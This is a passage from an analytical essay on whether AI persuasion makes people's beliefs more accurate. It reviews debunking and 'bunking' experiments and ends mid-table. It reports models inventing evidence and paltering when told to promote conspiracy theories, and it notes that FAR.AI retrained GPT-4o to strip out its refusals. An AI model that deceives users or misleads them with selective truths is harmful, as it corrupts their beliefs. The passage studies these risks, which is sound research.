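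The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found that the effect had not measurably weakened. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, but they had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. Costello told Axios, in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), that the lasting effect still needed to be replicated.

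Treated participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief, excluding the theory they had talked about, fell by about 3 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, and most of the fall remained at two months. Among theories that people had believed at the outset, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. In the second study, treated people also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory.

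### Why the influence looked legitimate

The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI, even though earlier work suggested that people are less receptive to messages with that label. They also hired a professional fact-checker to rate the 128 claims the model made in example conversations covering the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading, and found no political bias. On this evidence, the conversations meet conclusion-level truth, because nearly all the theories were false, and come very close to meeting claim-level truth.

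Many readers took the study that way. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Axios that it suggested "GPT can stand up for truth". The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave the study its top honours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026). When Popular Science raised the question of accuracy in *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*, Pennycook conceded that some of the evidence might be poor but said it was better to get the information than not.

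The fact-check is reassuring but small. If one claim in 50 had been false and the 128 checked claims were a random draw, the fact-checker would still have had about an 8% chance of finding no false ones. In a later experiment by the same team, the standard conversation with GPT-4 contained about 26 factual claims. At an error rate of one in 50, roughly four in ten such conversations would include at least one false claim. So the check makes frequent errors very unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular believer heard only true claims.

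It also rated each claim separately, so it could not detect omissions. Maria's chatbot, which told her about the vaccine trials but not the side effects, would have scored 100%. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to persuade, with no requirement to give a balanced account. Omissions matter less when a theory is plainly false, since there is little good evidence to leave out. But a believer's reasons often include something true, such as that a government lied on another occasion, and a fair reply would admit it.

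Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but the researchers did not tell them beforehand that it would try to change their minds. This falls short of Breakey's standard, since people can't consent to a tactic they don't know about. The same researchers later varied the conversation and found that the secrecy wasn't needed.

### Believers who were right

Some conspiracies really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. An AI that moves people only towards the truth should leave belief in these unchanged or strengthen it. In the second study, 1.2% of participants named a theory of this kind. The model had the same instructions for everyone, so it was instructed to talk these people out of a true belief.

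Their confidence rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, with a 95% interval from about −39 to +52. There were probably about 19 such people (1.2% of roughly 1,550), split between treatment and control. This interval is compatible with the AI severely reducing people's justified confidence, increasing it, or having no effect.

Costello and colleagues also report that the effect on true conspiracies differed from the effect on the others by about 21 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. That interval seems too narrow, because it gives the difference to within 13 points when one of the two effects is known only to within 46. The two figures may come from statistical models with different assumptions about how much people vary. With so few people, the wider interval seems the safer guide.

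The evidence is somewhat better for less plausible theories. GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of every theory in the second study on a five-point scale, and the researchers confirmed that all the theories in the most plausible category were true. The next category mixed true statements with harmless theories, and belief in these fell by 5.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Belief in the most implausible theories, about 30% of the total, fell by 16.3 points.

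The AI seems to have persuaded people less when their theory was more plausible. But the same model rated the plausibility and did the persuading, so the pattern may only mean that it argues better against theories it rates as implausible. It rated MK Ultra correctly. If it had wrongly rated a true theory as absurd, the believer's loss of confidence would have counted as a success under this check.

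Participants in the first study rated 15 false conspiracy theories and three true ones: MK Ultra, the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew, and Operation Northwoods, a US military proposal to stage attacks and blame Cuba. The researchers measured discernment, which is belief in the true items minus belief in the false ones. The conversation improved discernment by 1.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to 3. Belief in the false items fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group, which implies that belief in the true ones also fell, by roughly 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different analyses, but it suggests that part of the spillover was a general drop in belief in conspiracy theories, including true ones.

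### Taking the conversation apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tested which parts of the conversation mattered by changing one feature at a time and comparing each version with the standard conversation. The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants. The second used GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, and had 903.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
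|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard | 14.6 |
| Second | A single message tailored to the person's reasons | 11.8 |
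| Second | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Two further versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and the results were again close to those of the standard conversation. Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version the AI still said the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

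The 2025 version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect without counterevidence. In the newer analysis, the effect is small but clearly above zero, so emotional appeals might persuade people a little. The other comparisons are also less decisive than they look. The first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so telling people about the AI's aim might still make it modestly less persuasive.

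The researchers also used language models to classify what the AI had written. Factual rebuttals and references to sources were associated with larger drops in belief, while building rapport made no detectable difference. That is encouraging for anyone worried about Paul, the moon-hoax believer whom a chatbot flattered into doubting the hoax. It fits less well with what Jones and colleagues found about flattery, although their advisors were arguing over quiz answers, and rapport isn't quite the same as flattery. When the researchers asked persuaded participants what had changed their minds, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic.

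All this makes the conversations look like rational persuasion, which is a better defence of them than the truth of the conclusion. But the researchers acknowledge that the version without facts removed several things at once, including specific claims, citations and precision. Nobody varied whether the facts were *true*, and Paul's invented engineer is at least as specific and relevant as the reflectors that Ines read about. So *Just the Facts* supports the view that evidence, or what looks like evidence, persuades people, but it leaves open whether accurate evidence persuades them more than convincing inventions would.

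Belief in a conspiracy theory can also fall when people aren't shown any evidence. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* with a chatbot that only asked people about their reasons and doubts. Two other groups wrote down either their reasons for believing a theory or their reservations about it. Belief fell in all three groups, and by about as much in a fourth group that wrote down their reservations about ordinary statements on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

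The researchers did not include an untreated comparison group, so belief may have fallen partly because people who first give a high rating tend to give a lower one later. If the rest of the fall is real, inviting people to doubt a belief weakens it whether or not it is false. The method does well by the truth criterion when researchers use it on conspiracy theories, but it would do badly if someone used it on the belief that vaccines are safe.

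### Deeper beliefs and stubborn believers

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied a harder case than the moon hoax, whose believers may have little at stake. Antisemitic conspiracy theories have a long history and close ties to prejudice. The researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk their theory. A second group discussed working from home with the same model. A third read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments.

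The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated one, about as much as in the 2024 study, and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement. The second comparison helps rule out that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because the statement made that answer equally obvious.

Attitudes towards Jews did not change on average, but among the 266 participants who started out unfavourable, the debunking conversation raised favourability by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. If that holds up, correcting a false belief can have benefits well beyond the belief itself, which is a reason to care about truth. The conversation worked less well for people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

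The effects faded more than in 2024. About a month later, 896 participants returned, and by the researchers' main test about half of the original change in belief remained. Confidence in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70, so the effect shrank mostly because confidence in the control group also fell. Either way, a single conversation did not settle the matter for these people, and an evaluator who measured accuracy only on the day would overstate the lasting gain.

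*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also tests the method on recent theories about an assassination attempt, where the facts may still be coming in.

Paid survey participants may be unusually willing to listen, but the 2024 team also put a debunking chatbot on a public website. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the visitors who finished the conversation and shared their data. Of these, 61% became less certain of the theory they described, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The visitors were mostly white, highly educated and Democratic, there was no control group, and some were surely joking. Still, the results show that average belief can fall while many people become more certain. Dollman also tried the chatbot himself on the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He found it a little evasive until he asked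 for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the idea, when it gave its most convincing reply.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts from the 2024 study and discuss the participants who resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive about official sources, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have reinforced some people's beliefs or taught them to distrust chatbots in general. They also point out that a single paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words of conversation, so the 2024 study randomised who got the treatment but did not control its content.

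Their broader complaint is that a rating before and after a conversation can't distinguish someone who weighed the evidence from someone who deferred to a machine. The results on trust in AI answer part of this. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but that the effect was still nearly 11 points among people whose trust was well below average. Deference probably explains some of the effect and is unlikely to explain most of it. (Presenting the AI as a human expert made little difference either.)

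### Judging the next claim alone

If the conversations teach people how to weigh evidence, those people should be better at judging later claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that used a version of the 2024 study's instructions and could search the web. Finally, they judged new headlines with images, without help. Of 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

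Participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help than before the conversation. On the new items, which they judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items that participants mistook for real. Even so, the researchers classed 27% of participants as having moved from scepticism to believing that the AI was teaching them something.

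The researchers had removed the six news items that their system misclassified during preparation, so the chatbot always argued for the right answer. This makes the experiment close to a best case for the truth criterion. Nearly every conversation that changed someone's mind would have met that criterion, but by the end participants were no better at recognising fake news on their own.

The lack of any sign of learning is a firmer result than the decline, which can't safely be blamed on the chatbot. No group did the same task without AI, so tiredness, boredom or harder items might explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Each person also judged only a handful of items at a time.

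How the chatbot argues may matter. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to judge fake items better on their own afterwards, though slightly worse during the conversation. This is a correlation, and the researchers examined 21 strategies, so some links of this size would appear by chance. But it fits with *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), in which teaching people the persuasion tactics common in misinformation improved their judgment of unfamiliar claims without lowering their belief in true ones. Teaching tactics also doesn't require knowing in advance which claims are false.

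The decline can be reconciled with the 2024 spillover, in which belief in other conspiracy theories fell, if the spillover came from lower sympathy for conspiracy theories in general. Someone who has become warier of all such theories will doubt the next one about the CIA, even if it is true, and may be no better at telling whether a news photograph is fake.

### What pointed the conversations at the truth

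Random assignment and control conversations make it close to certain that the AI caused the fall in belief. The experiments that varied the conversations give good reason to think that evidence-heavy dialogue caused most of that fall, and the follow-ups show that much of it lasts for weeks or months. None of the researchers measured whether the influence was acceptable. Readers made that judgment themselves, and several features of the conversations could have justified it. The theories were false, the AI's claims were mostly accurate, it answered people's own reasons, and participants knew it was an AI and could argue back.

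The experiments combined these features, so they can't show which of them matters. Suppose two people's belief in a 9/11 conspiracy theory falls from 80 to 60, one because the AI answered her points about the collapse of the Twin Towers and the other because it asked her to think of the grieving families. Their accuracy improves equally, as Ines's and Paul's did. Anyone who is more comfortable with the first conversation is judging the conversations by something other than how accurate the resulting beliefs are.

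The accuracy gain also depends on the theories being false, which the researchers had to know independently of the conversations and ratings. In the standard conversation of the first *Just the Facts* experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. Allowing for the spread in people's ratings, that is an average accuracy gain of about 0.13 if the theories are false. If they had been true, the same messages and ratings would give a loss of about 0.09.

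In nearly all of these conversations the AI argued for the true side, because the researchers told it to argue against conspiracy theories, which are nearly always false. A few participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* uses the same format but has the AI argue for the theory in half of the conversations.

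## Experiments in which the same systems argue for false beliefs

The researchers call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking" and arguing against it "debunking". They posted *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* in January 2026 with three studies and 2,724 participants. The later version has a new title, some revised figures and a fourth study, and covers 3,996 American adults.

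The 2024 study recruited believers, who have little room to become more convinced, so this time the researchers wanted people who could move either way. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that would argue for the theory or one that would argue against it. In Study 1, both AIs got the same instructions except for which side to argue. They were told to build the most compelling case, argue like a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped.

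Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Arguing for a false theory (bunking) raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it (debunking) lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not clearly differ in size, either in Study 1 or in Study 2, which used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards. If someone starts at 50% belief in a false theory and moves by the Study 1 average, debunking increases their accuracy by 0.11 and bunking reduces it by 0.15.

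Random assignment makes it nearly certain that the AI caused the gap of almost 26 points between the two groups. It is harder to say which effect was larger, because no group had a neutral conversation. If belief would have fallen slightly anyway, as it did in the control groups of the earlier experiments, debunking was slightly weaker than it looks and bunking slightly stronger. Not every theory was plainly false, either, since some participants chose the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute.

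The researchers did not want to leave people misinformed, so they corrected everyone in the bunking groups. These participants read that the AI had probably given them false claims, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In Study 4, participants in the debunking group went through the same correction, and their belief stayed down even though the debunking AI had also made some false claims.

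Inspection undid the effects of the bunking and left those of the debunking in place, which gives some hope that truth wins in the end. But the inspector had the full transcript, knew the AI's instructions, and stepped in within minutes. Nobody does this outside an experiment. Because the false beliefs were corrected, the studies also can't show how long they would have lasted otherwise.

### Why truth had so little advantage

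The researchers think these conversations persuade by supplying a lot of relevant, specific evidence, and that people cannot check it while they talk. The amount of text supports this explanation. In Study 4, the AI wrote an average of about 2,580 words per conversation and the participant wrote about 120. Reading 2,580 words takes roughly ten minutes at an ordinary speed, and the median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes. Most participants barely had time to read the claims, so an invented fact could persuade them as well as a real one.

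In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written both honest and deceptive reasons. The deceptive reasons were more persuasive than the honest ones, and doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. But people did find a deceptive reason less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from it. Readers can catch a bad inference without knowing the subject, but to catch a false premise they need to know the facts or look them up.

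Prior knowledge may matter as well. Jones and colleagues, whose advisors argued for right or wrong quiz answers, found that arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Whether the answer was right made no difference when the AI announced it without discussion. Some wrong answers were also hard for the advisor to defend coherently. Everyone in the bunking studies was unsure, so if the finding about confidence carries over to conspiracy theories, those studies recruited the people among whom truth has the least advantage. They don't show that a chatbot could as easily persuade a historian that the moon landings were faked.

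Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it pushed them, so trust didn't help them tell good arguments from bad ones either. Frequent users of AI moved less, and political views made no reliable difference.

### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In Study 2, GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence. In Study 3, the researchers withdrew that permission and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Under these instructions, bunking raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11.

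Much of the drop came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often begun by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory because the facts did not support it. In the other conversations, belief must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average rise of 4.6.

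When the AI obeyed the constraint and still argued for the theory, it remained fairly persuasive, with 64% of the effect the standard model had when it was allowed to make things up. Debunking conversations in which the AI would have argued for the theory if told to had an effect only about 3 points larger, with an interval that just excludes zero.

The comparison between studies is weaker because Study 3 recruited new participants, who were about eleven years younger on average than those in Study 2. The researchers also didn't preregister a separate analysis for Study 3, and they label its results exploratory. But debunking worked about as well in all three studies, so it is unlikely that the new participants were simply harder to persuade.

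The AI could still raise belief by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Most of the bunking AI's claims were accurate even when it was free to lie. In Study 1, a separate AI fact-checker rated about a quarter of its claims for the theory as false. The 25% of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

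Suppose a chatbot is arguing that the American government staged the 9/11 attacks. It tells the user that a third skyscraper, 7 World Trade Center, collapsed that afternoon although no plane had hit it, that the official commission's report did not discuss the collapse, and that government investigators took seven years to publish their explanation. It adds that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks and blaming Cuba. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out the investigators' explanation that debris from the North Tower set the building on fire and the fire burned for hours until a critical column failed.

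A fact-checker who checked each of the chatbot's claims would find them all true. The same goes for Daphne, who told Charles only true things about a shop she knew was closed. True claims can therefore still lead people to a false conclusion. The researchers describe this as a contrast between "local" and "global" truth, and they expect paltering to be harder to detect than lying because there is no false statement for a fact-checker to flag.

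The constraint probably worked as well as it did because of the subject. Few true facts seem to suggest that the moon landing was staged, and a model that lists accurate facts soon reaches ones that refute the theory. On a question with good evidence on both sides, an AI could argue for either answer indefinitely without saying anything false.

### Newer models

Study 4 repeated the experiment with 1,272 people and four of the strongest models of the time. All four models had their developers' normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue *for* the theory.

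| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

When the researchers told the models to argue against the theory instead, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was therefore better at bunking than debunking, Gemini was better at debunking, and Grok was about equally good at both.

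When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 16%. People who talked to it therefore ended up doubting the theory more, whichever instruction it had received. GPT-5.2 was no less capable than the other models, so the difference must come from how the companies trained their models. The researchers conclude that developers can build this resistance into a powerful model, but only if they do so deliberately.

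The researchers tested that resistance only with a plain instruction that permitted lying, so it is unclear how well it would hold up against other methods. FAR.AI had already shown with GPT-4o that someone with access to a model's training can remove most of its refusals. A company that wanted to promote a falsehood could also choose one of the other three models.

The table also shows that Claude made the smallest share of false claims among the three models that complied, yet shifted people's beliefs the most. With three models this could easily be chance, but it fits the evidence on paltering and suggests that an AI loses little persuasive force by using false claims more selectively.

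### What people would say in public

In Study 4, the researchers measured public support for and opposition to the theories, as well as belief in them. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published anything. The researchers counted a post as public support if it favoured the theory and its author was more likely than not to share it, and counted opposition in the same way.

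After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead, support fell by 20.8 points.

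Changes in belief can't explain the gap, since Claude, Gemini and Grok moved private belief by similar amounts in both directions. Debunking also made people less willing to spread the theory even when it hadn't changed their minds. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately suspect, partly because sharing something false can hurt their reputation.

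If that is right, the harm from bunking may spread less than a test of private beliefs alone would suggest, because newly convinced people tend to keep quiet. But the asymmetry may favour respectable beliefs rather than true ones. Someone who learned in 1965 that the CIA was running secret mind-control experiments might also have hesitated to tell the neighbours. All the false positions in Study 4 were also disreputable, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

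### What a change of mind is worth as evidence

Average effects don't show a difference in how often large shifts occurred. Shifts of 40 points or more occurred in 16% of debunking conversations and 7% of bunking conversations. Someone who has just changed her mind can use this difference to estimate whether the AI was arguing for the side that the evidence supports.

Suppose Nadia was unsure about a theory, talked to a chatbot, and shifted her belief by 45 points. She doesn't know who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and beforehand she thought it equally likely to argue for the well-supported side or the badly supported one. If 200 people were in her position, 100 with each kind of chatbot, 16 of those who heard the well-supported side would move by 40 points or more, as would 7 of those who heard the badly supported side. So 16 of the 23 people with a shift like Nadia's, about 70%, would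 have heard the better-supported case.

Now suppose she had moved by 12 points, which is about average. Among the same 200 people, 84 who heard the well-supported side and 93 who heard the other would have shifted by less than 40 points. The chance that she heard the well-supported side is then 84 in 177, or 47%, close to the 50% she started with.

The calculation assumes that Nadia resembles the participants, who were American adults with no firm view, that her conversation resembles theirs, and that she knows roughly how far she has moved. It also assumes that the 16% and 7% reflect how well the evidence supports a side, but the studies can show only that large shifts against conspiracy theories were more common than large shifts towards them. Large shifts may favour the conventional view whether or not the evidence supports it. The scale could also produce some of the difference. A person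 who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, so if participants leaned even slightly towards their theories at the start, they had more room to move away from them than towards them.

The assumption of even starting odds matters most, because the answer depends mostly on what Nadia knows about the system and little on how thoroughly it convinced her. If she had good reason to think that the chatbot was 90% likely to be on the well-supported side, her large shift would raise that to 95%. If she suspected that a propaganda outfit ran it and put the probability at 20%, the same shift would raise it to only 36%.

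She would learn more if she knew which model it was. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether GPT-5.2 should argue for or against a false theory, and the model always complies when told to argue against it. Out of 200 conversations, it would argue against the theory in about 162 and for it in about 21. Anyone it tried to persuade would have an 88% chance of hearing the true side, before taking into account how much their belief had changed. With Claude Opus 4.6, the chance would be barely above 50%.

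### True by luck

Suppose Nadia's theory was that the American government staged 9/11, and that she talked to Grok 4 after an operator had instructed it to debunk the theory. If she moved by the average amount, her confidence fell from 50% to about 31%, which is closer to the truth. If the operator had instructed the same model to argue for the theory, it would probably have raised her confidence to about 71%, and she would have had no good way to tell the difference. Her belief came out accurate because of the operator's choice and owed little to her own judgment, so it is true partly by luck.

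In philosophers' standard example of this, a man glances at a clock that stopped twelve hours ago and forms a true belief about the time. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't *know* the time, since he would have believed the clock whatever it showed.

One objection is that luck plays a part in all learning. A child with a good history teacher could have had a bad one and believed him just as readily, but nobody denies that she has learned history. Epistemologists usually answer by separating luck in *getting* good evidence from luck in whether a belief turns out true *given* the evidence and how the person used it. The child was lucky to get her teacher, but he was a reliable source, whereas the man with the clock relied on one that could only be right by coincidence.

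Whether Nadia is more like the child or the man with the clock depends on who set up the chatbot. In the 2024 study, researchers who had good reason to think the theories false decided which side the AI would take, so their participants were a lot like the child. Someone who meets the same chatbot through an anonymous website is closer to the man with the clock, even if the conversation is identical. The luck argument therefore can't show that true beliefs from AI persuasion are always lucky. It shows that nobody can tell whether a true belief was lucky just from the belief and the conversation that produced it, and the truth criterion is based only on those two things.

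The results also justify the word "partly", because they favored true beliefs in three ways that have no equivalent in a stopped clock. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the true belief, GPT-5.2 resisted instructions to argue for the false one, and a correction that undid the bunking left debunked participants' new beliefs in place.

The clock example need not trouble a veritist, because the man does have the right time and will catch his train. But she should still tell him not to rely on the clock tomorrow. The luck argument lets her say that Nadia gained something, but it also gives her a reason, by her own standards, not to treat that gain as grounds for approving the system Nadia used.

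Ari Deller, the philosopher who compared AI arguments to fake diamonds, applies a related worry to arguments in general. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Deller argues that developers can train a system to be persuasive more easily than to be truthful, because people can report whether it persuaded them but often can't tell whether what it said was true. Deller therefore expects the persuasiveness of AI arguments to stop being a sign that they are sound.

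Deller says this creates an *undercutting defeater* for beliefs based on such arguments. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a computer program for reasoning, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to stop treating the evidence as a sign of the conclusion. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, she has no reason to think the wall is some other colour, but its looking red no longer tells her much. Deller thinks a convincing AI argument will be like the wall under the lamp. His point depends on how many arguments do mislead, rather than on the familiar sceptical point that any argument *might*.

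Nadia's 12-point shift is a small version of Deller's case. It was about as likely with a bad argument as with a good one, so it gave her almost no evidence about whether the claim was true. Her 45-point shift was still some evidence, which suggests that persuasion by AI systems has lost much, but not yet all, of its value as evidence. This applies only to people who are unsure and are talking to a system that might have been told to argue either side.

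The first step of Deller's argument looks less secure. GPT-5.2 nearly always made accurate claims and mostly refused to mislead, and a one-sentence instruction cut GPT-4o's bunking by more than half. Developers can evidently make a persuasive system more truthful, at least about theories that fact-checkers dealt with long ago. But Deller worries about questions on which people don't know enough to check the system, and the bunking studies hardly cover those.

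According to McKenna, Deller argues that people could not protect their knowledge by growing warier. If their wariness still let the AI's arguments through, nothing would change. If it were strong enough to keep those arguments out, people would reject good arguments along with bad ones and still lack knowledge. McKenna adds that wariness could also fail because there are more arguments than anyone can examine. Participants who had ten minutes to get through 2,580 words were already close to having more than they could examine.

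There may be a way out of Deller's dilemma, since people can learn to be wary of one source and not another. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to follow an always-correct advisor 67% of the time and an always-wrong one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they never learned to tell the two apart. But the feedback came from an answer key, and Jones and colleagues point out that many areas of life don't have one.

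## When the truth is not yet known, or the fact-checker is wrong

Sometimes the truth isn't known yet but will be established later. In the days after a shocking event, people come up with theories while the police are still interviewing witnesses, and nobody can rule those theories out as confidently as historians can rule out a faked moon landing. Anyone who applies the truth criterion then has to guess what investigators will conclude.

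*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, by the three researchers behind the 2024 debunking experiment and two colleagues, tested their method while facts were still emerging. The first experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second ran 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when the public knew somewhat more.

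### Debunking in the first week

The researchers analysed 472 American adults in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment, all of whom had described the event in at least partly conspiratorial terms. About half had a conversation with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the event. The rest either debated Gemini on whether cats or dogs make better companions or read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event.

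Gemini's training data ended before each event, so the researchers gave it a briefing based on news reports. The briefing separated confirmed facts, rumours that investigators or journalists had already disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive.

Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. The effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study, though that study included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more.

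It is surprising that the method worked on the Trump shooting, because the AI had little evidence to use. In experiments on older theories, Costello and colleagues had found that the AI lost most of its effect when it couldn't use evidence. So the researchers had GPT-4o classify every sentence the AI wrote, and checked a sample of its classifications against human ones. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that argued from facts or logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about classic conspiracy theories. The AI more often stressed how much was still unknown (by 7.2 points), recommended reliable sources (6.2) and asked questions that invited reflection (5.2). In the Kirk conversations it argued much as it did about the classic theories, but said more about the harm that conspiracy theories do.

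GPT-4 wrote the older conversations and Gemini wrote the new ones, so some of the difference may come from the model. The methods weren't varied at random either, so it's unclear whether the appeals to caution were what persuaded people.

If the AI debunked early theories with advice like "early reports are often wrong" and "a gap in the record isn't proof of a cover-up", that is awkward for the truth criterion. The advice is good, but it lowers confidence in any early theory, including a correct one. The researchers say they would hope debunking fails against a real conspiracy, at least if evidence of it were available. In the first week, such evidence usually isn't available. The public learned about MK Ultra more than twenty years after the CIA started it.

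People rated their own theory at about 81 on average after the chat about pets and at about 74 after the debunking conversation. For someone who moved from 81 to 74, accuracy rises by 0.11 if the theory is false and falls by 0.03 if it is true. An evaluator can't tell which figure to use until the investigation is over.

The results on trust were similar. In the Trump experiment, the conversation did not clearly raise trust in the official explanation (2.4 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 6.5). The researchers suggest that this was because officials had explained little beyond admitting that security had failed. People became a little less sure of their own theory without becoming surer of anything else, which seems reasonable given how little was known that week. In the Kirk experiment, where officials had given an account, the conversation raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the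 chat about pets, but not clearly more than reading the list did.

According to the Trump briefing, the authorities were still looking into possible accomplices, but Gemini's instructions were to persuade people out of conspiracy theories about the shooting. Someone who mildly suspected an accomplice held a view that investigators had not yet ruled out. In 34 of the Kirk conversations meant to debunk, about one in 30, Gemini told the participant that Kirk had not been killed, even though its briefing described the killing. Only seven of these participants were among the 1,042, so the errors barely affected the results, but we should expect such errors when an event is newer than the model.

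The follow-ups gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police caught a second gunman near him, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth, or that most people would never hear it. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking had made no detectable difference to their suspicions (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). The debunked group's belief in conspiracy theories generally was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers corrected for who had returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.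 It is also hard to score for accuracy, because nobody knows whether the truth about a shooting will come out.

### What the evidence supported at the time

Suppose today's evidence supports 10% confidence in some claim, and Omar is 20% confident in it. A chatbot could lower his confidence to 10%, to match the evidence, or all the way to 0%. The table shows the accuracy gain in each case. The last column weights the two possible outcomes by their probabilities, 90% that the claim is false and 10% that it is true.

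| Omar's confidence afterwards | Gain if the claim is false | Gain if the claim is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
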